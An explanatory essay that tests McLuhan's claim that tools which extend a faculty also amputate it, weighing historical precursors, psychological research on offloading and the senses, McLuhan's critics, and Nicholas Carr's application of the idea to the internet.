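# McLuhan's extension and amputation applied to AI: do tools that amplify some skills weaken others?

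## What is the claim that tools strengthen some skills and weaken others?

The claim is that a tool extends a human faculty beyond the body, as a wheel extends the foot, and by doing so numbs or amputates that faculty. In other words, people who use a tool do better at a task while they have it and grow worse at the same task without it. The best-known version comes from *Understanding Media* (1964) by Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian literary scholar. Writers have since applied the idea to the internet and now to AI.

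A driver moves to a new city and follows a satellite navigator from the first day. She arrives on time and rarely gets lost. Two years later her phone dies a few streets from home and she has no idea which way to turn. The navigator may have weakened her sense of direction, but she may also have had a poor one before she bought it, and people who get lost easily have more reason to buy one. To tell, we would need to know how well she would have managed after two years of driving the same streets with a map, and nobody can observe that directly.

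Psychologists already had this worry about ordinary devices. Armitage and Redshaw (2024) wrote in *Can you help me?* that people now use their devices to store information, do arithmetic, search Google and find the way home "with no good sense of the downstream effects on our unaided cognition". Each of those aids takes over a fairly narrow job, while a chatbot can draft a letter, summarise a book, fix a program and suggest an argument, often for the same person in one afternoon. The claim has come back in large part because chatbots can do so many tasks, including some that schools use to teach people to think. McLuhan expected something of the sort. He wrote in the introduction to his book that the last of the human extensions would be "the technological simulation of consciousness".

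### McLuhan and the word "medium"

McLuhan (1911–1980) entered the University of Manitoba planning to become an engineer and left with a master's degree in English literature, according to the biographical sketch in Playboy's *Marshall McLuhan Interview* (1969). After a spell at Cambridge, he taught at the University of Wisconsin, where he could not understand his American students and began to study their popular culture to reach them. Later, at the University of Toronto, he belonged to a circle that scholars now call the Toronto School, which included the economic historian Harold Innis and the classicist Eric Havelock. Its members believed that a society's means of communication shape how its people think.

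McLuhan used the word "medium" for any technology, not only for newspapers, radio and television as most people do, so his claim about media also applies to tools such as axes and ladders. He defined a medium as "any extension of ourselves", gave chapters of *Understanding Media* to clothing, money, clocks, the bicycle and weapons, and told Playboy that his definition ran "from clothing to the computer".

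McLuhan cared less about skills than most people who now borrow from him. By amputation he mainly meant numbing. He thought the nervous system dulls a faculty that a technology overstimulates, and the balance among the senses shifts. He later recast his thinking as the tetrad, four questions about what any medium enhances, makes obsolete, retrieves and reverses into. Whether a person can still do long division or find the railway station is a much narrower question, but people can test it. McLuhan said he was "completely ready to junk any statement I've ever made" if events went against it.

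### Rousseau's axe and Emerson's coach

The claim is much older than McLuhan. A character in one of Plato's dialogues complains that writing will make people forgetful, and in the eighteenth century Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a similar complaint about tools for the body. His *A Dissertation on the Origin and Foundation of the Inequality of Mankind* (1755), better known as the *Discourse on Inequality*, describes a human being in a state of nature, whom he calls the savage. The savage's body is his only instrument, and he can do things with it that civilised people cannot, "for want of practice". Rousseau asks whether the savage could have broken so large a branch with his bare arm if he had owned an axe, thrown a stone so hard if he had owned a sling, climbed so nimbly with a ladder to hand, or run so fast if he had kept a horse.

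Rousseau then proposes a contest. He says a civilised man with his machines around him would easily beat a savage, but the savage would win by even more if both were naked and unarmed. The design is surprisingly modern because it compares the same people with and without their tools. But Rousseau never ran the contest, and he warned his readers that he was offering "mere conditional and hypothetical reasonings", not history. The facts he did use came from travellers' tales, such as the claim that people at the Cape of Good Hope could see ships with the naked eye from as far off as the Dutch could with telescopes.

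Ralph Waldo Emerson stated the complaint as a general rule in *Self-Reliance* (1841): "For every thing that is given, something is taken." He wrote that civilised man has built a coach but lost the use of his feet, that he owns a fine Geneva watch but can no longer tell the hour by the sun, and that his notebooks impair his memory. Because the man in the street can always look up the stars in a nautical almanac, he does not know a single one in the sky. A newspaper columnist of the past twenty years could have written the same about search engines.

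Emerson also went further than Rousseau, claiming that society "recedes as fast on one side as it gains on the other", which means that the losses exactly cancel the gains. Nothing in the essay shows this, and it is hard to see what evidence could, since there is no common unit for comparing the value of a watch with the value of telling time by the sun. His only physical evidence is a report that a New Zealander would heal in a day or two from an axe blow that would kill a white man, and Emerson himself qualifies it with "if the traveller tell us truly".

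Emerson and Rousseau also compared different people, rather than the same people before and after adopting a tool. Emerson's man in the street most likely never learned the stars, and Rousseau's civilised man, who grew up with an axe, never built the strength to tear down a branch. The word "amputation" suggests the loss of an ability, which these men probably never had.

### Terms for what a person gains and loses

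Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with a tool, and unaided skill is how well the same person does it without the tool. "Unaided" means without a particular tool, since a driver without her navigator still has road signs and a student in an exam still has a pencil. A test of unaided skill should therefore specify which tool is removed.

Atrophy is the loss of an unaided skill that the person once had, as when a driver who knew a city for ten years forgets it after relying on GPS. Non-acquisition is the failure to develop a skill because a tool did the work during learning, as when a driver has followed GPS since her first lesson. The most likely cause of both, which Rousseau had already identified, is displaced practice, meaning practice that stops or never starts because the tool does that part of the task.

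Psychologists call handing part of a mental task to something outside the head cognitive offloading. The standard definition, from Risko and Gilbert in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), is slightly wider: any physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task. Tilting the head to read rotated text and setting a reminder on a phone both count. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, distinguish actions that don't change the outside world, such as counting on the fingers, from those that do, such as writing a note. Armitage and Redshaw point out that the help doesn't have to come from a device, since people have always asked others to remember things and solve problems for them.

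People offload selectively. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reviews research finding that people rely more on their own memory when putting information into a device takes more time or effort, and use the device more when it takes less. This gives some reason to expect more offloading as tools become quicker and easier to use. Offloading is not itself a loss of ability, though, so whether it leaves people less able has to be measured separately.

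### Effects with a tool and effects of it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is working with it, from effects *of* it, which show up later when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* (Salomon, 1998) explains the difference using a metronome. If a pianist plays more rhythmically while the metronome ticks, that is an effect with it, and if she comes away with a better sense of rhythm in general, that is an effect of it.

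Salomon and colleagues mostly had benefits in mind, and hoped that work with computers would leave an "educationally valued cognitive residue". But their definition allows the residue to be good or bad, and by 1998 Salomon himself was worrying that students who hopped from link to link on the web might come to organise their own knowledge as a set of flimsy associations. In these terms, the claim about extension and amputation is that the effect with a tool is positive and the effect of it, the residue, is negative.

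In this invented example, four drivers each attempt 20 trips to unfamiliar addresses, and their score is the number of trips they finish without a wrong turn. Ana and Ben are experienced drivers, while Cara and Dev have just passed their tests. Ana and Cara use a map all year, and Ben and Dev use a navigator.

| Driver | Unaided score, January | Unaided score, December | Score with a navigator, December |
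|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (experienced, map) | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Ben (experienced, navigator) | 12 | 8 | 19 |
| Cara (new, map) | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Dev (new, navigator) | 4 | 6 | 19 |

Ana shows roughly how Ben would have done without a navigator. In December, Ben completes 19 trips with his navigator and 8 without it, while Ana completes 13 without one. Over the year his assisted performance has risen and his unaided skill has fallen, so his is a case of atrophy.

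Dev's loss is harder to spot. His unaided score rose from 4 to 6, so a researcher who tested only him, in January and December, would report that he had improved. The loss appears only in comparison with Cara, who reached 12. Failing to learn a skill never shows up as a decline, so a study of learners needs a comparison group that learned without the tool. It also needs to assign the tool at random, or the poor navigators may all end up in Dev's group.

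In the table, the navigator gives Ben 11 extra trips in December and Ana only 5. Most of that difference comes from the decline in Ben's own skill. Users who judge a tool by how lost they feel without it will therefore rate it more highly the more it has weakened their own skill.

The unaided score may not matter if the navigator is always in the car. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, raised a similar question about a student who keeps excellent notes on 1066. Under most theories of learning, only what is in her head counts. Perkins proposed to count the student and the notebook as one system, the "person-plus", and asked what difference it makes whether an idea is inside or outside her head, provided she can get at it easily. On this view Ben has improved from 12 to 19 with the navigator, and his unaided score of 8 describes a situation he is rarely in. Perkins granted, though, that even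 a well-indexed notebook is not as good as facts firmly in memory. Unaided skill also has practical uses, because phones die and a person who cannot do a task at all will struggle to notice when the tool does it badly. How much a lost skill matters probably varies a great deal from one task to the next, and a real loss is not always a serious one.

Tools do not automatically improve assisted performance either. Perkins used the term "fingertip effect" for the belief that people will make good use of any support within reach, which he thought was false. He cited research in which students using word processors mostly fixed spelling, grammar and small points of style. Experienced writers used the same software to restructure whole texts, as they had already done more laboriously by hand. In that case at least, how much people gained from the tool depended on the skills they already had.

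### How strong is the claim?

People who repeat McLuhan's idea often shift between claims of different strength. The strongest is that every tool weakens the faculty it extends. Emerson wrote in similar terms, and so did McLuhan, who called every invention "an extension or self-amputation" of the body. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, and the metronome would be one if it works as Salomon supposed. A defender could reply that some other faculty must have suffered, perhaps the pianist's patience. But if the loss can occur in any faculty, no result could count against the claim. The universal claim is worth testing only when its defender names the faculty in advance.

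A more modest claim is that most tools, or the typical one, leave people less able when they work without them. A single counterexample, such as the metronome, doesn't refute this. But the familiar examples are a biased sample, because they come from people who had already noticed a loss and went looking for a tool to blame, and hardly anyone writes about a skill that a new tool left alone. It is also unclear how to count tools, since a pencil and a chatbot are one tool each but displace very different amounts of practice.

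The most cautious claim is that some tools weaken some skills under conditions that one can state beforehand. This version is also the most useful to a teacher or an employer, who needs to know which tools to worry about. Several such conditions have been proposed. Rousseau pointed to practice. Salomon and colleagues argued that effects *with* and effects *of* a technology both depend on the user's "mindful engagement". Perkins, discussing teachers, books and programs that make decisions on a learner's behalf, thought the outcome depended on how wise the support is and whether the learner eventually gets to make those decisions alone.

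Conditions like these are easy to misuse. If a researcher calls a student unmindful because the student lost the skill, then mindfulness cannot explain the loss. Researchers have to measure engagement or practice separately from the skill, and before they take the tool away.

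## How did McLuhan think an extension causes an amputation, and does his argument hold?

In "The Gadget Lover", the fourth chapter of *Understanding Media*, McLuhan argued that overload causes extension and amputation at once, rather than one causing the other. He thought that when a faculty is under too much strain, a tool takes over its function and the nervous system numbs the part of the body that used to perform it. His argument rests on a medical hypothesis that he presented as a finding, and on an account of the senses that most later evidence contradicts. His remark that people stop noticing the tools they use every day is much more believable, and it doesn't depend on the physiology.

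### From overload to the wheel

"The Gadget Lover" begins with Narcissus, the young man in Greek myth who could not stop looking at his reflection in a pool. McLuhan objected to the usual reading, in which Narcissus falls in love with himself, because Narcissus thought he was looking at somebody else. McLuhan connected the name with *narcosis*, from the Greek for numbness, and took the myth to be about people who are fascinated by an extension of themselves without recognising it as theirs.

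McLuhan explained the numbness with an idea he took from Hans Selye, the physiologist who had made "stress" a medical term, and Adolphe Jonas, a doctor who had published *Irritation and Counterirritation* in 1962. According to McLuhan, both held that the body resorts to "autoamputation" when it cannot locate or avoid whatever is irritating it. In this account, the central nervous system protects itself by cutting off the organ, sense or function that is causing the trouble. McLuhan thought everyday phrases like "jump out of my skin" and "flipping my lid" expressed a similar idea.

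McLuhan used their idea to explain inventions, though he conceded that neither man had intended it for that purpose. His example was the wheel. Writing and money speed up trade, so people have more goods to move, and the load strains the foot. To relieve the strain, people transfer the foot's work to a wheel. He called the wheel a "counter-irritant", meaning something that eases one irritation by setting up another. A wheel does nothing except roll, so it does the foot's job far more intensely than any foot could. The nervous system can bear this amplification "only through numbness or blocking of perception". Because the user is numb, he cannot see that the wheel is a part of himself that he has put outside his body.

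The user then adjusts himself to the tool. McLuhan called such a person a "servomechanism", an engineering term for a device that keeps correcting itself to follow a signal, as a thermostat follows the temperature. He wrote that an Indian is the servomechanism of his canoe, a cowboy of his horse and an executive of his clock. An executive who eats because it is one o'clock, whether or not he is hungry, would be a fair example.

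McLuhan thought that a faculty comes under strain before there is any tool, and that the tool is the body's way of getting rid of that faculty. Most people assume the opposite order, in which someone starts using a tool and the faculty weakens afterwards.

The story of the wheel is therefore partly a historical claim, and the dates do not fit it. A clay pot from Bronocice in Poland, made around 3500 BC, has drawings that look like wagons, and its makers had neither writing nor coins. McLuhan could have replied that some other pressure must have strained their feet. But that would reduce his argument to the claim that people invent things when they have too much to do, which is often true but is not evidence of amputation.

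### Numbness and lost skill

In his 1969 interview with Playboy, McLuhan described the numbing that an extension causes as "self-protective" and said that it cuts the affected area off from "conscious awareness of what's happening to it". People end up as unaware of what a technology does to them as a fish is of water. Those who quote him on amputation today usually mean that the wheel weakens the foot, but his passage on the wheel doesn't say that the foot gets weaker or that people lose the ability to walk.

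In the case of the driver who has followed a navigator for two years, McLuhan would have cared less about how many trips she can finish without it than about whether she has come to think of her city as a series of left and right turns without noticing the change. To test this, a researcher would have to find out how she pictures the city and then ask whether she thinks the navigator has changed that picture, rather than take the navigator away.

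McLuhan thought numbness could even be useful. He believed literacy had given Western people the power "to act without reacting", and his example was the surgeon, who would be helpless if he became emotionally involved in the operation. When Playboy's interviewer asked why he wanted to wake people from a numbness that protected them, McLuhan answered that older media had worked slowly enough for societies to absorb them, but electric media were changing everything almost at once.

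McLuhan sometimes came closer to the modern claim. In the same interview he said that literate people had allowed the rich emotions of tribal life "to wither", and he spoke of "the resultant atrophy of the unconscious". But he was talking about feeling and imagination, and he measured neither. The nearest he came to evidence was a remark that a single generation of literacy was enough to pull an African out of the tribe.

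Popular versions also tend to apply "amputation" to faculties that the tool doesn't extend. In "The Gadget Lover", a person loses the faculty that the tool does extend, so the wheel amputates the foot and a calculator would presumably amputate arithmetic. Satellite navigation may have made drivers impatient, but that is not an amputation in this sense. McLuhan had a separate idea, sense ratios, for losses in other faculties.

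### "Sensation is always 100 per cent"

A sense ratio is the relative share of each sense in a person's total perception. McLuhan compared perception to colour. Both always total 100 per cent, he wrote, but the proportions within them can vary without limit, as the amounts of red and blue can in a purple. He thought that when a technology intensifies hearing, it affects touch, taste and sight at once, and he called this readjustment "closure".

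McLuhan expected television's effect to depend on which senses a culture already relied on. He thought it had opened Americans, whom he considered intensely visual, to spoken languages, food and the plastic arts. Europeans, he thought, relied more on hearing and touch, and television had made them more visual and drawn them to American styles of packaging and dress. But he saw no way for anyone to refuse the new ratio among the senses.

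If the senses share a fixed total, a gain in one has to come out of the others, and practice cannot prevent the loss. The loss should also arrive as quickly as the gain. If skills instead fade through disuse, a person who keeps practising should keep the skill, however much she uses the tool in between, and any loss should develop slowly, over months.

The trouble is that percentages always add up to 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man takes in 50 units by sight, 30 by hearing and 20 by touch, and then buys a radio.

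| | Before the radio | After, if the total cannot grow | After, if the total can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 50 (50%) | 36 (36%) | 50 (36%) |
| Hearing | 30 (30%) | 50 (50%) | 70 (50%) |
| Touch | 20 (20%) | 14 (14%) | 20 (14%) |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 140 |

The percentages are the same, and add up to 100, whether or not the total amount of sensation can grow. If it can, a person can hear much more without seeing or feeling any less. An extension therefore causes an amputation in McLuhan's argument only if the total is fixed, and he gave no evidence that it is.

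McLuhan's idea of sense ratios also fits poorly with his claim about numbness. In his account, the phonetic alphabet extends the eye, so if the nervous system numbs whatever a technology extends, readers should have dulled eyes. But he told Playboy that the alphabet put sight "at the head of the hierarchy of senses" and diminished hearing, touch, taste and smell. *Laws of Media* (1988), which his son Eric finished after McLuhan's death, also places the numbness elsewhere, holding that when one area of experience grows stronger, "another is diminished or numbed". The best way to reconcile the two accounts is probably to say that readers see perfectly well but are unaware of how much seeing they do. That gives up the idea that numbness is a loss of sensation.

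### What Selye and Jonas had shown

In 1936 Selye reported that rats reacted to cold, surgery, exhausting exercise and various drugs with much the same changes, including enlarged adrenal glands and stomach ulcers. Later physiologists kept the idea of a general stress response but qualified it, because different kinds of stress produced different mixtures of hormones. None of this work is about a body cutting off one of its own functions.

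That part of McLuhan's argument came from Jonas, who offered it as a guess. *Jonas on 'Jimmy'* (2026), published on McLuhan's New Sciences, a website that studies McLuhan's sources, quotes one of Jonas's cases at length. Jimmy was an irritable man with severe headaches who took five to ten aspirins a day. Repeated medical check-ups found nothing. Jonas reasoned from "the hypothesis that the brain will not tolerate excessive stimulation", and concluded that the tightening muscles around Jimmy's skull were the visible part of an "autoamputative process". A single patient cannot show that this explanation is better than the ordinary one, that tense people get headaches.

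McLuhan stated as fact a mechanism that his source, Jonas, had only postulated. *Light as ‘pure information’* (2026), a page of posts on the website McLuhan's New Sciences, compares a passage from "The Gadget Lover" with the passage in Jonas on which McLuhan modelled it. Jonas describes a man who steps through a faulty lift door, falls six feet and lands unhurt. The man feels almost nothing at first, and only later trembles and sweats. Jonas attributes the initial numbness to a "postulated protective mechanism". McLuhan tells nearly the same story but writes that the victim feels nothing "because the central nervous system has to be protected".

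He may have had personal reasons to find Jonas convincing. McLuhan had suffered from headaches and blackouts since the late 1950s, and in 1960 he had a stroke so serious that his friends called a priest to give him the last rites. The website suggests that he recognised himself in Jimmy, and that his writing about electric technology numbing the nervous system partly described his own condition. This is speculation, although it fits the dates, and it has no bearing on whether the theory is right.

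The lift-shaft story has some basis in fact, because badly injured people sometimes feel little pain at first. Henry Beecher, an American army doctor, reported in *Pain in Men Wounded in Battle* (1946) that about three-quarters of the seriously wounded soldiers he questioned wanted nothing for their pain. But this numbness concerns pain, follows a sudden injury and wears off. For McLuhan's argument to hold, the numbness would have to affect perception in general, follow the adoption of something as mild as a clock, and last for as long as people use it, which for the alphabet is nearly three thousand years.

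His other physical example was the audiac, a dental device that let patients turn up a loud noise in their headphones until they no longer felt the drill. In 1963, the pain psychologist Ronald Melzack and two colleagues tested the principle using very cold water instead of a drill. People tolerated the pain for longer when they heard the noise and the experimenters also told them strongly that it would work, but the noise alone did not help. So the effect probably depended more on expectation than on the nervous system shutting down one sense because another was overloaded.

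People do stop noticing familiar tools, as McLuhan said, but the explanation doesn't require shock. People stop noticing most things that stay the same, including the hum of a refrigerator and the watch on their wrist.

### Testing the fixed total

At any given moment, attention behaves a little like McLuhan's 100 per cent. James Macdonald and Nilli Lavie (2011) gave people an easy or a hard visual task and played an unexpected tone, and more people missed the tone during the hard task. However, the senses seem to share only some resources. John Duncan and colleagues (1997) found that attending to one target interfered with noticing another when both were sounds or both were sights, but not when one was a sound and the other a sight. These effects also last only seconds, and people who miss a tone while concentrating have not lost any hearing.

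Blindness is a better test, since a fixed total implies that the other senses should expand when sight is lost. McLuhan and McLuhan relied on *And There Was Light*, a memoir by the blind French writer Jacques Lusseyran, who wrote that blindness gave a "sudden and often disturbing sharpness" to hearing and touch. Experiments partly support his account. Nadia Lessard and colleagues (1998) found that some people who had been blind from an early age located sounds with one ear more accurately than sighted people did.

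The gains are uneven, though. Monica Gori and colleagues (2014) played three sounds in a row to people blind from birth and asked whether the middle one came from nearer the first or the last. The blind participants did much worse than sighted people. One likely reason is that children use sight to calibrate their sense of where sounds come from. Lacking sight therefore seems to have weakened their hearing in this task, which should not happen if the senses share a fixed total.

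The most useful evidence on this question comes from a study of touch by Michael Wong and colleagues (2011), which measured how fine a pattern people could feel with their fingertips and lips. Blind people did better than sighted people with their fingertips but not with their lips, and Braille readers' most sensitive finger was the one they read with. The improvement followed practice, because if losing sight released a share of sensation for the remaining senses, the lips should have improved too.

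Learning to read is even closer to McLuhan's own case. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom had never learned to read and some of whom had learned only as adults. In readers, a patch of the left visual cortex responded strongly to print and slightly less to faces than it did in people who could not read. This small trade-off within one region is probably the closest thing in brain research to a sense ratio. But an area that processes speech also responded more strongly to speech in readers, whereas McLuhan had said that the alphabet gave more weight to sight and less to hearing.

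### Attempts to measure media effects

McLuhan's colleagues in Toronto tried to measure the effects of media. In 1954 they presented the same half-hour of material on preliterate languages to four randomly chosen groups of students, by television, by radio, in a lecture hall or in print, and then gave everyone the same quiz. The television group did best, followed by the radio group. When the experimenters repeated the test with the material adapted to each medium's strengths, such as sound effects, a blackboard or striking typography, the radio group did better than the television group. The anthropologist Edmund Carpenter wrote about the work in "Certain Media Biases" (cited in Clark, 2017, *Footnotes*).

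McLuhan explained the switch by calling television a "cool" medium, meaning it supplies little detail and the audience fills in the rest, so adding detail spoils it. He came up with this explanation after seeing the result. The quiz also measured how much students took in from a medium during half an hour, which is assisted performance, and nobody tested whether their senses had changed.

In the later 1960s McLuhan worked with Daniel Cappon, a Toronto psychiatrist, on a test of people's sensory preferences. He hoped to test a whole population before and after it got television. That would have been the right experiment, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

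In his last years McLuhan moved the argument from the senses to the two halves of the brain. McLuhan and McLuhan wrote that "technologies themselves, regardless of content, produce a hemispheric bias in the users". They linked the left hemisphere with sequence, logic and the alphabet, and the right with patterns, music and oral cultures. They thought television was pushing the West toward the right hemisphere.

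McLuhan and McLuhan cite two experiments. Herbert Krugman, an advertising researcher, recorded the brain waves of a woman who was reading when a television came on. She looked up, and in under two minutes her brain was producing mostly alpha waves, a slow rhythm associated with relaxation. In the other experiment, half of an audience watched a film by light reflected from a screen and half by light that came through it, as with a television. The reflected-light group wrote about editing and narrative, and the other group wrote about how the film felt. McLuhan and McLuhan give no numbers for the film experiment, and they do not say who judged the answers or whether the judge knew which group had written them. Krugman's recording shows that one woman relaxed in front of a television, but alpha waves do not indicate which hemisphere is dominant.

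The two hemispheres do differ, and in most people the left one handles most of the work of speech. But Jared Nielsen and colleagues (2013) analysed brain scans of 1,011 people and found no sign that some people have a stronger left side overall and others a stronger right. McLuhan and McLuhan also predicted that a programme of alphabetic literacy would give China "a completely left-hemisphere cultural bias" in a generation or so. Chinese children today learn the alphabetic system pinyin as an aid to pronunciation and typing, but they still read characters. The McLuhans also wrote that "there is no way to quantify the right hemisphere", on the same page as Krugman's results, which they called quantitative. If that is so, no measurement could support their claim either.

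### The tetrad

McLuhan developed the tetrad to answer critics who said his work was not science. The project began when his publisher asked for a second edition of *Understanding Media*. Eric McLuhan recalled that his father spent nearly two years asking everyone he met what makes a statement scientific. He found his answer in the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *Objective Knowledge* that a scientific statement is one that somebody could disprove. Father and son then looked for statements about media that anyone could check. They found three of the tetrad's four by the end of the first afternoon and the fourth about three weeks later.

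In July 1974 McLuhan set out the four in a letter to Selye, the same physiologist whose work he had borrowed ten years earlier. He called them "phases in the response to every technology", according to Kuhns, in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*. He published versions in the journals *Technology and Culture* in 1975 and *Et cetera* in 1977. In *Laws of Media* they became questions that a person should ask all at once, about effects that happen together. The book's remarks on the motor car answer all four:

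- **What does it enhance?** The car enhances private mobility.
- **What does it make obsolete?** It pushes aside the old organisation of the city in favour of the suburb.
- **What does it retrieve?** It brings back the horse and buggy, which had disappeared from the streets and returned in film Westerns.
- **What does it reverse into when people push it to its limit?** At high speed or in great numbers, cars stop behaving like separate vehicles and traffic "flows" like water.

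Walking does not appear in this tetrad. In Eric McLuhan's preface, the idea that followed extension was "closure", the dulling of one area of experience when another grows. In the finished list, the matching question is what the new thing pushes aside, and the answers are about cities, clothes-lines and bookkeepers. The tetrad is therefore a poor guide to whether a person has lost a skill, although people often cite it for that. Writers have since drawn up tetrads for AI.

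A tool can make a skill obsolete in the McLuhans' sense while many people keep it in full. McLuhan and McLuhan wrote that "obsolescence is not the end of anything" and called it the beginning of aesthetics. Films became available as an art form once television had replaced them as everyday entertainment. Few people now need to ride a horse to get anywhere, but plenty ride well for pleasure.

The tetrad is hard to refute. Eric McLuhan said that his father spent the rest of his life looking for a fifth law and for a case in which one of the four failed, but found neither. People tried the questions on cancer remedies, business procedures and Newton's laws of motion, and they "worked". Popper would have found this worrying, because a law has to rule something out. The user of a tetrad can choose almost any answer that fits. If a technology has not reversed into anything, the user can say that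 people may not have pushed it far enough. If somebody objects that an answer is lame, the preface invites the reader to help find a better one.

The book limits its laws to human products and claims they "reveal nothing about animal products, such as webs or dams or nests". But the tetrad's four questions work just as well on a beaver's dam. The dam enhances the depth of the water, makes the running stream obsolete, retrieves the lake that was there after the last ice age and, when the beaver builds it too high, reverses into a flood. The questions' success with human inventions is therefore weak evidence for the laws. A real test would require several people to answer the questions separately for a new device, write down their answers and check them years later.

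Henry Venable, a critic who compared the tetrads with the logic of the philosopher C. S. Peirce, published "Flaws in McLuhan's Laws" in *Technology and Culture* in 1976. *Laws of the Media in the 1970s*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, reprints McLuhan's reply. He wrote that the tetrads are "analogical", that there are no logical connections between the four parts, and that he and Venable did not even disagree, because there was "simply no point of contact whatever". This is a fair reply to someone who expects a syllogism, but an analogy can only be apt or inapt, and nobody can disprove one. McLuhan therefore could not defend the tetrad as an analogy and also present it as a falsifiable law, as the argument of *Laws of Media* required.

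### Williams, Miller and Eco

The Welsh cultural critic and historian Raymond Williams made the best-known objection in *Television: Technology and Cultural Form* (1974). He charged McLuhan with technological determinism, the view that technology changes society by its own force and people merely adapt. Williams argued that if the medium causes everything else in history, it no longer matters who owns a medium, who wanted it or what they do with it. But governments and companies developed television for their own purposes, and different countries used it in different ways.

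McLuhan told Playboy that even if Hitler had given botany lectures, some other demagogue would have used radio to "retribalize the Germans". He allowed that a medium affects each culture differently, and he insisted that people who understood media could "anticipate and control them". But he thought this control came from awareness, and he called it a delusion "that it is how a medium is used that counts". Applied to skills, this would mean that a student who checks her own sums with a calculator should suffer the same amputation as one who never does a sum without it. That is a strong claim, and an experiment could easily test it.

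Jonathan Miller, a theatre director who had qualified as a doctor, criticised McLuhan's account of the senses in his book *McLuhan* (1971). He doubted that the balance among the senses works in anything like the way McLuhan described. He concluded that he could find no actual truth in the work, only the possibility of truth that comes from being shocked by "a gigantic system of lies". The research on blindness and reading mostly supports Miller.

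The Italian semiotician Umberto Eco thought the fault in McLuhan's argument lay in the word "medium". In essays from 1967, including "Cogito Interruptus", he complained that McLuhan set facts side by side without an argument to connect them, and that he used one word for things as different as an alphabet, a light bulb and a suit of clothes. An alphabet is a code and a telephone wire is a channel, so there is no reason to expect them to affect people in the same way. Eco also pointed out that people interpret what reaches them, so a chief who wears an alarm clock round his neck as jewellery does not become the clock's servomechanism.

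McLuhan usually answered critics by saying that he had no theory to defend. He told Playboy that he used facts as "tentative probes", and he compared himself to a safe-cracker who gropes and listens until the tumblers fall. In the 1975 article he wrote that his purpose was "to invite criticism", as long as it addressed the substance of his thoughts and not his rhetoric. A year later, in his reply to Venable, he was less welcoming and attributed the objections to a "uniform response of hostility" among Western readers to any study of the psychic effects of technology.

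A probe can be useful even if it is false, because it may lead somebody to look in the right place. But anyone who defends McLuhan this way cannot also cite him as evidence that calculators or chatbots weaken the mind. He did not write tentatively, either. *Proxemics and Prosthetics* shows that he turned the biologist J. Z. Young's "speculative suggestion" about how the brain recovers from disturbance into "the inevitable drive for 'closure'". He had likewise presented Jonas's postulated mechanism as a fact about the nervous system.

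A later defender, writing in *McLuhan Studies*, complained that hostile reviewers of *Laws of Media* had not tried the book's "kit" before judging it. The complaint is reasonable, but applying the kit to beavers does not help McLuhan's case. Another defence, Cavell's *Remediating McLuhan*, gives biology a central place and stresses that McLuhan saw human beings as products of technology as well as its makers. This two-way relationship is a strength of "The Gadget Lover", where McLuhan wrote that people are perpetually modified by their tools and keep finding new ways to modify those tools. It does not require every change to be a loss.

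The most drastic defence comes from *McLuhan and Plato 4*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, which holds that by "media" McLuhan meant forms of awareness within a person, and that devices act only as something like catalysts. This reading protects him from most of the evidence about senses and brains, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement to Playboy that his definition included "any technology whatever" that extends the body and the senses. If it is correct, the wheel and the foot were only a figure of speech, and his argument makes no prediction about what a navigation device or a calculator does to the person who uses it.

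## How has the theory been applied to the internet and to AI?

Most writers who apply McLuhan to digital technology use him to warn about lost skills. The best known is Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology, who argued in *The Shallows* (2010) that the internet makes people quicker at finding information and worse at concentrating. More recently, several groups of researchers have filled in McLuhan's tetrad for generative AI. All of them expect users who rely on it too much to lose some ability, but they based this on brainstorming and reading other people's work, without testing anyone. Scholars also disagree about whether AI is an extension of a person at all, since some systems now act by themselves.

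### Carr and *The Shallows*

Carr used to lose himself in long books, but by 2008, when he published the essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", his attention drifted after two or three pages. In *The Shallows* he explained this with McLuhan's idea that a tool numbs whatever it amplifies, though he took numbing to mean a loss of ability, which McLuhan mostly did not. Carr wrote that a weaver who switched to a power loom made far more cloth but lost some dexterity and feel for the fabric. Many of the people who worked power looms had never woven by hand, so this example has the same fault as Rousseau's example of the axe.

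Carr argued that the internet changes the brain because the brain adapts to whatever a person does often, and people use the internet for hours every day. Printed books trained readers to follow a long line of thought. A web page is full of links and alerts, and at every link the reader has to decide whether to click. These decisions take up working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about, so less of the text reaches long-term memory. Carr thought that people who skim and jump all day strengthen those habits, and that their concentration is weaker even after they put the screen away.

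Carr had good evidence for his claim about links. Diana DeStefano and Jo-Anne LeFevre reviewed experiments on hypertext in 2007 and concluded that the extra decisions links require tended to make reading harder. Pablo Delgado and colleagues (2018) pooled 54 studies and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on screens. But these studies compare how well people read in different formats at the time of the test, so they don't show that years on the web have made anyone worse at reading a printed book, which is what Carr claimed.

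Carr relied for that claim partly on brain scans by the psychiatrist Gary Small. People who were new to the internet spent an hour a day online, and after five days their brain activity during a web search looked much like that of experienced users. They had evidently learned something, but the scans don't show that they had lost anything. An experiment by the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen gave Carr better support. Van Nimwegen asked people to solve a puzzle by moving coloured balls between boxes, some using software that guided them and others using a bare version. The guided group started faster, but the unguided group overtook them and eight months later solved the puzzle nearly twice as fast. The guided group failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had, and the result concerns helpful software in general more than the internet.

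The psychologist Steven Pinker replied to such worries in *The New York Times* in 2010. He wrote that the brain changes whenever a person learns something, but that experience does not remake its basic capacities and practice at one skill does little for others. This is a fair answer to the claim that skimming web pages harms the mind in general, but a weaker answer to the claim that people who stop reading long books get worse at reading them. If skills are as specific as Pinker said, practicing other skills will not maintain the ability to read long books.

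The American internet writer Clay Shirky doubted there had been much to lose. He thought few people had ever read *War and Peace*, and that television had pushed literary reading aside long before the web got people reading and writing again. Neither he nor Carr had measurements of the same readers before and after they went online.

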